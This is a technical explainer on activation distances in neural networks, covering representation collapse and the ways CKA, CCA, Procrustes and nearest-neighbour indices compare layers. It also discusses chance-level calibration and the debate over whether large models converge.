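# Activation distances in neural networks and how to tell real change from collapse

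## What activation distances measure and how a representation can collapse

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of numerical steps. The numbers it produces along the way are its activations, and an activation distance measures how far apart two sets of activations are. Researchers use these distances to compare networks, to track how training changes a single network, and to find out whether a network treats two inputs as the same. Some training methods adjust the network to make a chosen distance small.

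A small distance is hard to interpret on its own. The network may have stopped separating two inputs that its designers wanted it to treat alike. But its activation vectors may also have become shorter for all inputs, much less varied, or nearly identical. Machine-learning papers often call a layer's activations its "representation" and the loss of variety "representation collapse".

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

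Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the layer's width. The list a layer produces for one input is an activation, which is a vector, or a point in a space with *d* axes. Stacking the activations for *n* inputs as rows gives an activation matrix with *n* rows and *d* columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines internal similarity using this matrix and a fixed set of inputs. These reference inputs have to stay the same between measurements, because new inputs change the matrix even when the network has not changed.

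Current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token with a vector called an embedding. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a language model has one activation per token per layer. Getting a single activation for a whole prompt requires picking a position, often the last, or averaging over several.

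### Two comparisons that share a name

Activation distance can mean how far apart two models' activations are on the same inputs, for instance before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). It can also mean how far apart one model's activations are for two different inputs. Self-other overlap training, for example, reduces the second kind of distance, between a model's activations for prompts about itself and for matched prompts about someone else.

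Activation distances are harder to interpret between models than within one, because two separately trained networks have no reason to store the same information in the same coordinate. Subtracting coordinate 5 of one from coordinate 5 of the other may therefore mean nothing. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The rotated copy's activations would still be far from the original's. Within one model, both activations use the same coordinates, so subtracting them makes sense. A model and its fine-tuned copy fall between these cases because they start with the same coordinates, but training can change them.

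### Three basic measures

Take two activations of width three, a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2).

The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), it is (1 − 2)² + (2 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² = 2.

The mean squared error (MSE) divides that sum by the number of coordinates, which gives 2/3, or about 0.67. Dividing makes layers of different widths easier to compare.

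Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the product of the two lengths. Here the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and both vectors have length 3, so the cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Scaling both vectors by the same factor changes their squared distance but not their cosine similarity. If both shrink to a tenth of their length, the squared distance falls from 2 to 0.02 and the cosine similarity stays at 0.89. For vectors of length 1, each measure can be calculated from the other, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. After a and b are rescaled to length 1, their squared distance is 2/9, whether calculated directly or from the cosine similarity.

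### Why zero distance is easy to reach

Some training methods show a network pairs of inputs and reward it for making the distance within each pair small. A layer can achieve this without learning what the paired inputs have in common, by ignoring its input. If its weights are all zero, it outputs its constant offset, the same vector c, for every input, so the distance within every pair is zero. Later layers then can't distinguish between inputs, because all of them arrive as c. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) state in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* that minimising the distance alone leads to a constant representation in image models that learn by matching altered copies of the same picture.

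Researchers commonly use a linear probe to check whether a layer still carries a given piece of information. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) defines a probe as a linear classifier trained on the activations of a single layer without affecting the network. It compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. In ResNet-50, an image network, probes trained to predict an image's category had an error rate of 99 percent at the input and 31 percent at the last block measured.

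A probe's high accuracy does not prove that training put the information in the network. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers alone brought the error down from 8 to 2 percent. High accuracy also does not prove that the network uses the information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution about what follows from the mere presence of information. A probe's failure is more useful for detecting collapse, because no probe can do better than guessing when the activations are constant.

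In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder to minimise the squared distance between its outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, then trained a linear classifier on the features it had learned. They compared three versions of this setup. The first had no protection against collapse, the second rescaled each of the 128 output coordinates to a standard deviation of 1, and the third also removed the correlations between coordinates.

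| Version of the encoder | Training loss (squared distance) | Spread per coordinate | Correlation between coordinates | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 35.44% |
| Rescaled | 7.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 70.85% |
| Rescaled and decorrelated | 39.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 84.41% |

Ranking the encoders by distance reverses their ranking by usefulness. The plain encoder reached a perfect distance score by giving the same output for every picture. Its 35 percent accuracy is still above the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten categories, probably because the classifier uses an earlier part of the encoder than the final outputs that collapsed. Training is unlikely to escape that state because, as Hua and colleagues note, almost no gradient (the signal used to update the weights) flows back once all outputs are the same.

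Scale explains part of the reversal. When 128 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1, the average squared distance between two unrelated pictures is 256. The rescaled encoder's loss is about 3 percent of that, and the decorrelated encoder's is about 15 percent. Comparing the loss with the distance between unrelated pictures also shows that the plain encoder has collapsed, because it puts unrelated pictures at distance zero too. But the rescaled encoder, with a correlation of 0.99, still looks better than the decorrelated encoder, which works better.

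### Three ways to get a small distance for the wrong reason

In a small example, a layer of width two starts with the activations (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2) for four inputs.

Complete collapse means that the layer gives nearly the same activation for every input: all four become, say, (1, 1).

In dimensional collapse, activations still vary, but along far fewer directions than before. The four activations become (2, 0), (0, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 0), so the second and fourth inputs now have the same activation.

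Norm shrinkage means that all activations get shorter by about the same factor while their arrangement stays the same. Dividing the four activations by 100 gives (0.02, 0), (0, 0.02), (−0.02, 0) and (0, −0.02). Every squared distance becomes 10,000 times smaller, but the angles don't change, and the next layer could undo the shrinkage by multiplying by 100.

Dimensional collapse is harder to judge than norm shrinkage, which by itself destroys no information, or complete collapse, which destroys all of it. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the rescaled encoder's outputs had dimensionally collapsed almost onto a single line, and its accuracy was 14 points lower than the decorrelated encoder's. Yet *iQRL* (2024), a paper on training agents by trial and error, reasonably argues that a representation should often be a lower-dimensional summary of the input. *What shapes the loss landscape of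 self-supervised learning?* (2022), a mathematical analysis of simple linear models, also identifies conditions under which dimensional collapse helps.

Collapse is easy to miss when the coordinates vary a good deal but vary together. The activations (2, 2), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2) are well spread in both coordinates, but they all lie on one line. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) describes this pattern and points out that an earlier check based on the standard deviation of each coordinate cannot detect it.

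### Counting the directions in use

The remedy is to measure spread along the directions in which the activations vary, which may not line up with the coordinate axes. One subtracts the mean activation from every row of the activation matrix and computes the covariance matrix, a *d*-by-*d* table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvalues give the variance along *d* perpendicular directions, and their sum is the total variance. In the four-input example, the eigenvalues are (2, 2) at the start, (2, 0) after dimensional collapse, (0, 0) after complete collapse and (0.0002, 0.0002) after norm shrinkage.

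Subtracting the mean matters because activations often share a large common component. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how similar language models' answers are, reports that this common direction dominates the eigenvalues unless the mean is subtracted. A varied set of activations can then appear to have only one dimension.

A layer in a language model has thousands of eigenvalues, so researchers condense them into one number, commonly the effective rank or the participation ratio. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

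If a layer has the eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1), each share of the variance is 1/4, the entropy is ln 4, and the effective rank is 4. The participation ratio is 4² / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 16/4 = 4. With the eigenvalues (4, 0, 0, 0), the total variance is the same, but one share is 1 and the others are 0. The entropy is 0, so the effective rank is e⁰ = 1, and the participation ratio is 16/16 = 1. In both examples, the two measures equal the number of directions with nonzero variance.

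Between these extremes, the effective rank and the participation ratio differ. For the eigenvalues (3, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), they are about 2.3 and 1.7, respectively. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank. The gap arises because entropy is more sensitive to small eigenvalues. The names also need checking, because *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio.

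Neither number depends on scale. Multiplying all eigenvalues by one ten-thousandth changes neither, so they can't detect norm shrinkage. A layer that gives almost the same vector for every input, plus a little noise of equal variance in every direction, can still reach the maximum of 4. For an exactly constant layer, both formulas divide zero by zero. Both numbers therefore need to be read alongside the total variance. They are also limited by the number of inputs. After the mean is subtracted, the activations for 100 reference inputs span at most 99 directions, however wide the layer is.

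No single effective rank is healthy for every network. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) trained an image encoder and a text encoder to predict the activations of hidden parts of their inputs. On held-out data, the image encoder, which was 1,280 coordinates wide, settled at an effective rank of just under 5 and stayed there. The text encoder had a similar effective rank of about 4.7 for much of its training, then fell to 1.57 while its training loss went down. A version of the text encoder trained separately on more data did no better than chance at classifying film reviews. In this case, the drop from the earlier value is more informative than the value itself.

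### What counts as meaningful change

A training method that reduces a distance has produced meaningful change if the intended distinction has become smaller, other distinctions have survived, and the model's behaviour has changed accordingly. Suppose developers want a language model to give the same answer whether a question is asked politely or rudely. The distance between the activations for the two versions should shrink relative to the distances between activations for unrelated questions. Questions about chemistry and questions about cooking should remain as easy to tell apart as before. The model's answers should also stop depending on tone.

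Complete collapse brings the polite and rude versions together, as intended, but it also brings together chemistry and cooking, which should stay apart. Norm shrinkage reduces the distance between the polite and rude versions, but it reduces every other distance by the same factor, so their relative distance doesn't change. Dimensional collapse is harder to identify because success would also remove a direction, the one that encodes tone. In a layer that uses hundreds of directions, losing one barely changes the effective rank, and the change would be the same if that direction had encoded something valuable. Separate probes for tone and topic can distinguish these outcomes.

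The condition on behaviour is there because, as Klabunde and colleagues stress, two models may give similar outputs from dissimilar activations, and seemingly similar activations may still lead to different outputs. For example, the polite and rude questions could end up very close together in one layer, and a later layer could amplify the small difference that remains. Only the model's answers would show that it still responds to the two kinds of question differently.

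## Comparing networks with similarity indices, 2008 to 2026

Two networks can arrange the same inputs in the same way and still be far apart in raw distance, as with the rotated residual stream. In the earlier example, the layer of width two has activations (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2) for four inputs. A second network might give those inputs the activations (0, 2), (−2, 0), (0, −2) and (2, 0), which are the first network's activations turned by 90 degrees. The squared distance between each input's two activations is then 8, even though the distance between any two inputs is the same in both networks.

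Researchers therefore compare separately trained networks with similarity indices, formulas that turn two layers' activation matrices into one score. An index is invariant to a change if applying that change to one of the layers doesn't alter the score. Invariance to rotation covers turning, mirroring and reordering the coordinates. Invariance to scaling covers multiplying a whole layer by one positive factor. Invariance to any invertible linear map, meaning one that another linear map can undo, is much broader. It also covers stretching one direction a hundredfold and leaving the others alone.

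In the formulas below, X and Y are the activation matrices of two layers for the same *n* inputs, with each layer's mean activation subtracted from its rows. ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M.

### Comparing the distances between inputs

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. Recordings from a brain region and activations from a network have no coordinates in common, so RSA never subtracts one from the other. It starts with the distances between inputs within each system. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give it in this form:

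RSA(X, Y) = rank correlation between the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise distances in X and those in Y.

Suppose the distances in one network are 1 between a dog and a wolf, 5 between the dog and a car, and 5.5 between the wolf and the car. In another network, the same distances are 10, 40 and 45. The pairs have the same order by distance in both networks, so RSA is 1. With Euclidean distances, RSA is invariant to rotation and scaling. Rotation can change another common distance, one minus the correlation between two activations' coordinates, because the correlation subtracts each activation's own average across coordinates.

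### Canonical correlation and its limit

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s, finds a weighted sum of X's coordinates and a weighted sum of Y's coordinates whose values over the *n* inputs correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is ρ₁. The next pair of weighted sums, which must be uncorrelated with the ones before it, gives ρ₂, and so on. The usual score is the mean, (ρ₁ + … + ρᵣ)/*r*, where *r* is the number of pairs.

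CCA is invariant to any invertible linear map. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced singular vector CCA (SVCCA) in 2017, argued for this invariance because the next layer could cancel such a map. If a matrix A changes the activations from X to XA, changing the next weights from W to A⁻¹W gives the same product XW. SVCCA drops the directions with little variance, which are often noise, and runs CCA on the rest. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos, Raghu and Bengio proposed in 2018, keeps all directions and replaces the mean with a weighted mean, Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ. PWCCA scores may not match between implementations because the weight αᵢ is computed in different ways. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compute it from how strongly the layer's coordinates project onto the i-th weighted sum, while Gröger and colleagues follow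 the published code and add up the absolute values of the weighted sum itself.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that no index with this broad invariance can distinguish two layers whose width is at least the number of inputs. Let X and Y be two layers of width *d* ≥ *n* whose *n* activations are linearly independent, as they almost always are at this width. The proof has three steps.

1. Add *d* − *n* further vectors to the rows of X so that together they span the whole space, and do the same for Y.
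2. A linear map can send any full set of independent vectors to any other, so there is an invertible matrix A with XA = Y.
3. The index doesn't change when A is applied. Its score for X against a third layer Z therefore equals its score for Y against Z.

Because X and Y were arbitrary, every such layer gets the same score against Z, even one filled with random numbers. For a language-model layer with 4,096 coordinates, CCA would need well over 4,096 reference inputs to distinguish a related layer from an unrelated one.

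Kornblith and colleagues also object to the invariance itself. Gradient descent learns faster along directions with high variance, so stretching a direction changes how a network trains. Networks that start from different random weights also develop similar high-variance directions, so the relative variance of directions carries information that CCA discards.

### Procrustes distance and centered kernel alignment

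Allowing only rotations avoids the problem. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after turning or mirroring one layer to fit the other as closely as possible:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖.

A singular value decomposition of XᵀY gives the best Q directly. The formula needs layers of equal width, but researchers can pad the narrower layer with zeros. Of the indices here, only Procrustes distance responds to overall scale, and it stops doing so if researchers first rescale both layers.

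Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which returns to the comparison of inputs with one another. For each layer, one makes an *n*-by-*n* table of the dot products between all pairs of activations. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long vectors. The same number comes from the activation matrices directly:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

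Rotations leave dot products unchanged, and the denominator cancels any overall scaling factor, so CKA is invariant to rotation and scaling but not to other linear maps. A variant, RBF CKA, replaces each dot product with exp(−distance²/2σ²). When σ is small, only very close pairs count.

CKA and CCA both measure the overlap between the principal directions of variation in X and Y, but they weight those directions differently. The directions are uᵢ for X and vⱼ for Y, each expressed as a pattern over the *n* inputs, and their eigenvalues are λᵢ and μⱼ. The mean squared canonical correlation adds up (uᵢ · vⱼ)² over all pairs of directions with equal weight. CKA adds up λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² and then normalises, so directions with large eigenvalues dominate it. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two image networks trained on ten categories, the networks shared only about ten directions in the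 64-coordinate layer before the output.

To test the indices, they trained ten copies of a small image network from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one at the same depth.

| Index | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
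| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression of one layer on the other | 45.4% |
| Numerator of linear CKA alone | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, three values of σ | 80.6% to 99.3% |

Random guessing among nine layers would be right about 11 percent of the time, so most of the CCA variants did no better than chance. Their equal weighting of large and tiny directions is a more likely cause than the theorem. The theorem doesn't directly apply here because the widest layer had 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 coordinates, fewer than the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10.

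CKA's advantage was much smaller on transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models, using 75,804 tokens, and every index did far better than chance. On activations taken after the residual sum, which correspond to the residual stream, linear CKA matched 73.6 percent of the sublayers, the mean squared canonical correlation matched 95.2 percent, and RBF CKA with its best σ matched 98.1 percent. So CCA can work well when inputs greatly outnumber coordinates, and linear CKA isn't necessarily the best choice for language models despite its near-perfect score on image networks.

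Later theory complicates the claim that scale carries information. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it using only linear maps. Under an idealised form of gradient descent, two runs on the same data reach equally good solutions that differ by an invertible linear map. The random starting weights determine how much this map stretches each direction, so CKA between the runs stays below 1 however much data they train on. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes CKA approach 1 as the data grows. In this model, at least, the training procedure determines whether CKA's sensitivity to stretching reflects what the network learned or its random starting weights. Shi and colleagues report that several of the theorem's predictions failed in experiments on networks that did not meet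 its assumptions.

### Comparing nearest neighbours

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola popularised a more local index in 2024, mutual *k*-nearest neighbours (mKNN). For each input i, one lists the *k* inputs closest to it in X, called N_X(i), and the *k* closest in Y, called N_Y(i). The score is the average overlap:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / *k*.

If *k* is 10 and the two lists for each input share three members on average, the score is 0.3. Any change that preserves every input's *k* nearest neighbours leaves mKNN unchanged, even a nonlinear one that distorts all the distances.

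| Index | Compares | Invariant to rotation | Invariant to scaling | Invariant to any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distances | Order of the distances between inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCA | Best-correlated directions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Best-correlated directions with high variance | Yes | Yes | Only if the same directions survive the cut |
| PWCCA, as Kornblith and colleagues define it | Best-correlated directions, weighted | No | Yes | No |
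| Procrustes distance | Activations after the best rotation | Yes | No | No |
| Linear CKA | Dot products between inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| mKNN | Lists of nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | No |

### Why unrelated layers score above zero

Two unrelated layers can have a CKA of 0.4, so a score of 0.4 on this 0-to-1 scale does not necessarily mean that two layers are moderately similar. Gröger and colleagues show why unrelated layers can score this high.

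Let X and Y contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let both layers have width *d*. The matrix YᵀX/(*n* − 1) holds an estimated covariance for every pair of coordinates, *d*² of them in all. Each true covariance is 0, but an estimate from *n* inputs misses by about 1/√(*n* − 1), so its square averages 1/(*n* − 1). CKA squares the errors before adding them, which prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. They add up to *d*²/(*n* − 1). When *n* is much larger than *d*, ‖XᵀX‖/(*n* − 1) and ‖YᵀY‖/(*n* − 1) are each about √*d*, so dividing by both gives

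chance level of CKA ≈ (*d*²/(*n* − 1)) / (√*d* · √*d*) = *d*/(*n* − 1), or roughly *d*/*n*.

With 100 coordinates and 1,000 inputs, unrelated layers score about 0.1. As layers get wider, the denominator also grows, and this chance level approaches 1 without exceeding it.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the chance level of CKA that accounts for this. If the activations of X and Y are paired at random, the average CKA is √(PR_X · PR_Y)/(*n* − 1), where PR is the participation ratio and *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with a participation ratio of 50 have a chance level of about 0.05, whether they are 1,000 or 8,000 coordinates wide. At a participation ratio of 400, the chance level is 0.39. If a layer loses dimensions during training, its chance level also falls, so raw CKA scores from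 before and after are hard to compare.

The chance level of mKNN is easier to derive. If the layers are unrelated, the *k* neighbours of an input in Y are chosen at random from the other *n* − 1 inputs. Each of its *k* neighbours in X is among them with probability *k*/(*n* − 1), so the expected score is also *k*/(*n* − 1). For *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, that is just under 0.01. Researchers can use the same *k* for every comparison, even when the models differ in width.

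In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, Procrustes similarity rises with width, much as CKA does. The mean canonical correlation of unrelated layers peaks when the width roughly equals the number of inputs. PWCCA climbs towards its maximum beyond that point, SVCCA changes little, and RSA stays near zero at every width.

Width also inflates CKA when the layers are related. Gröger and colleagues consider two layers that each mix a shared signal with separate noise, so that CKA would be ρ² with unlimited inputs, where ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the signal. With *n* fixed, the measured CKA tends to 1 as the width grows, whatever ρ is. In a very wide random layer, all activations are nearly perpendicular and equally long, so the two tables of dot products look alike for reasons unrelated to the signal. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that wider image networks learn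 more similar representations, with CKA approaching 1. Some of that rise could come from width alone, and only a comparison with a chance level would show how much.

### Removing the bias from CKA

Much of the inflation comes from the diagonal of the two tables, where every input meets itself. Those entries are large in both tables even if nothing else matches. In 2012, Song and colleagues published an unbiased version of the quantity in CKA's numerator, building on a form from 2007. With K and L as the tables of dot products after setting their diagonals to zero, sum(M) as the total of all entries of M, and tr(M) as the total of its diagonal, it is

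[tr(KL) + sum(K) sum(L)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2 sum(KL)/(*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3)).

Debiased CKA uses this expression in both the numerator and the denominator. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe recommended it in 2024 for comparing brains and networks. Shi and colleagues proved that its average over shuffled pairings is exactly 0, so individual scores can be slightly negative. Chun and colleagues developed another correction in 2025, for cases where researchers observe only a sample of a system's coordinates.

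These corrections apply to CKA only. They also don't address a second kind of inflation, which comes from choosing among layers.

### Why the best of many layer pairs scores too high

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model should correspond to which layer of another, so researchers often compute the index for every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs. Even if the models are unrelated, the scores vary around their chance level, so the highest of the 1,024 lies above that level.

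Gröger and colleagues show that if the scores have mean μ and typical spread σ, the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where C is a constant. The bound holds even though neighbouring layers resemble each other. Going from two-layer to 128-layer models raises M from 4 to 16,384, but √(log M) only from about 1.2 to 3.1. In simulations with random layers, the highest CKA score still rose with the number of layers. Larger language models tend to be both deeper and wider, so their best scores can rise for two reasons unrelated to what they learned.

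### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth with a permutation baseline that works for any index. The procedure for one pair of layers is as follows.

1. Compute the score s for the correct pairing of activations.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that the activation for one input in X now sits beside the activation for some other input in Y, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles.
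3. Sort all K + 1 scores and read off a threshold τ near the top. With 200 shuffles and a significance level of 5 percent, τ is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores.
4. Compute the p-value, (1 + the number of shuffles that scored at least s)/(K + 1).
5. Compute the calibrated score, max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

Shuffling breaks only the pairing between the two layers and keeps each layer's width, scale and eigenvalues. The shuffled scores therefore show what two such layers would score by chance, without assuming that activations follow a bell curve. After correction, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50 and 0.56 if the threshold is 0.10, while a perfect score stays at 1.

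If the reported score is the highest over many layer pairs, each shuffle has to repeat that selection. It applies the same reordering to all layers of the second model, recomputes the score for every layer pair and keeps the highest. The threshold comes from these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work, because selecting the highest calibrated score inflates the result again.

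The method assumes the inputs are interchangeable. This assumption fails when the reference inputs are tokens from a few documents, because tokens from the same document resemble each other and an unrestricted shuffle breaks up that resemblance along with the pairing. Gröger and colleagues advise restricting the shuffles in such cases, for example by permuting within groups.

### Do large models converge?

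In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some train on images and others on text. Their evidence was that vision and language models arrange matched pictures and captions more similarly as the models improve.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts from Wikipedia, 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each of the 204 model pairs, they took the best score over all layer pairs. They then calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 model pairs.

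| Index | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but that the evidence for convergence on overall geometry largely disappears. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The table supports the claim about neighbours well, but "largely disappears" is strong wording for a correlation of 0.45. The result also concerns only whether similarity rises with capability, since all 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both CKA and mKNN.

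One of their checks shows that a high raw score can mean little. With a very small σ, RBF CKA counts only pairs of inputs that are extremely close together. Raw scores between vision and language models were close to 1 because each input resembled only itself in both models. After calibration, the scores fell to about 0. Gröger and colleagues take this to mean that the models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are.

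Three other papers from 2026 dispute what converges. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested the neighbour evidence on much larger collections of images and captions. As the collection grows, the nearest match to a given item gets closer in both a vision model and a language model, but it is often no longer the same match in both. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper found that mKNN collapses unless *k* grows in proportion to the collection, and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that the larger test measures something different, because agreement has to hold over far shorter distances. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1 percent of 1,024 inputs, but the nearest 0.001 percent of a million. In their own tests, mKNN stayed close to stable when *k* grew with the number of inputs.

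You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. To separate the two differences, they built a global index that ignores the size of distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, which connects all *n* inputs using the *n* − 1 links with the smallest total length, and then counted the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with model capability, and its rank correlation with mKNN across the 204 model pairs was 0.968.

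You et al. then weighted each shared link less the more its length differed between the two models. Under a tolerant rule, the local score kept 86 percent of its original value and the global score kept 83 percent. Under a rule a hundred times stricter, both kept about 6 percent. Part of this drop comes from the stricter rule itself, which reduces a link's weight almost to zero when its length differs by 10 percent. The trend with capability also flattened, which is more informative than the drop.

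The spanning tree probably does not show global agreement. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88 percent of those shared by vision and language models. The overlap of the trees is therefore mostly mKNN with *k* = 1, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968.

Shi and colleagues' main objection to Gröger and colleagues is that calibrating a maximum can itself erase a trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because it depends on their participation ratios. The threshold for the maximum mostly reflects the layer pair with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.50 and its highest chance level is 0.10, while a large model's best score is 0.60 and its highest chance level is 0.40. With these chance levels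 as thresholds, the calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.33, so the small model now scores higher. This problem does not affect mKNN because its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) for every layer.

In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the maximum changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers chosen in advance, halfway through the model or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that convergence on overall geometry remains an open question.

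Debiased CKA should help settle it, because its chance level is 0 at every layer. By Shi and colleagues' formula, its shuffled scores are typically about √(2/(*n*(*n* − 3))) in size, or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Even the highest shuffled score among several hundred layer pairs should be small, so calibration should barely change this index. That is hard to reconcile with the drop from 0.65 to −0.01 in Gröger and colleagues' table, unless the raw debiased scores were also tiny.

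A low CKA also doesn't always mean that two models learned different relations between inputs. Shi and colleagues analyse two contrastive training objectives, which pull matching items together and push others apart, in a simplified setting with a finite set of inputs. With enough data, both objectives produce models with the same order of distances between all inputs. But if a squared distance is D in one model, it is 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a constant of the training objective, which compresses long distances more than short ones. The two models have the same neighbours and spanning trees, but their CKA is below 1.

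### What the indices do with a collapsed layer

These indices were designed to compare healthy networks. Their formulas determine how they respond to collapse, and the four-input example is small enough to work out by hand. The table compares the original layer with three altered copies: one divided by 100, one with the same activation for every input, and one that has lost its second direction. For Procrustes, the table uses Gröger and colleagues' conversion to a similarity, which is 1 minus the distance divided by the norm of the reference layer, here the original. For mKNN, *k* is 2.

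| Index | Norm shrinkage | Constant layer | Dimensional collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distances | 1 | Undefined | 0 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1 | Undefined | 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.01 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | Undefined | 0.71 |
| mKNN | 1 | 0.67 on average, with ties broken at random | 0.75 |

Procrustes similarity is the only index in the table that responds to norm shrinkage. The others are invariant to scaling, so dividing a layer by 100 or by a million leaves them at 1.

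For a constant layer, subtracting the mean leaves a matrix of zeros, and CKA becomes 0/0. Software that adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero reports 0 instead. All distances are equal, so the mKNN score depends on how the code breaks ties. Random tie-breaking gives the chance level, which is 2/3 with only four inputs. If the code breaks ties by the order of the inputs, two constant layers get the same neighbour lists and a perfect score of 1.

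A nearly constant layer is more misleading. The activations (1.002, 1), (1, 1.002), (0.998, 1) and (1, 0.998) are almost identical, so for practical purposes the layer has collapsed completely. But subtracting the mean leaves the original layer divided by 1,000, and RSA, CCA, CKA and mKNN all equal 1.

If the small remaining differences are random noise, CKA falls to its chance level, which can still look like weak similarity. Noise of equal variance in 4,096 directions has a participation ratio of about 820 on 1,024 inputs. If the original layer has a participation ratio of 50, the expected raw CKA between it and the noise is √(50 × 820)/1,023, or about 0.2, even though the noise carries no information about the inputs.

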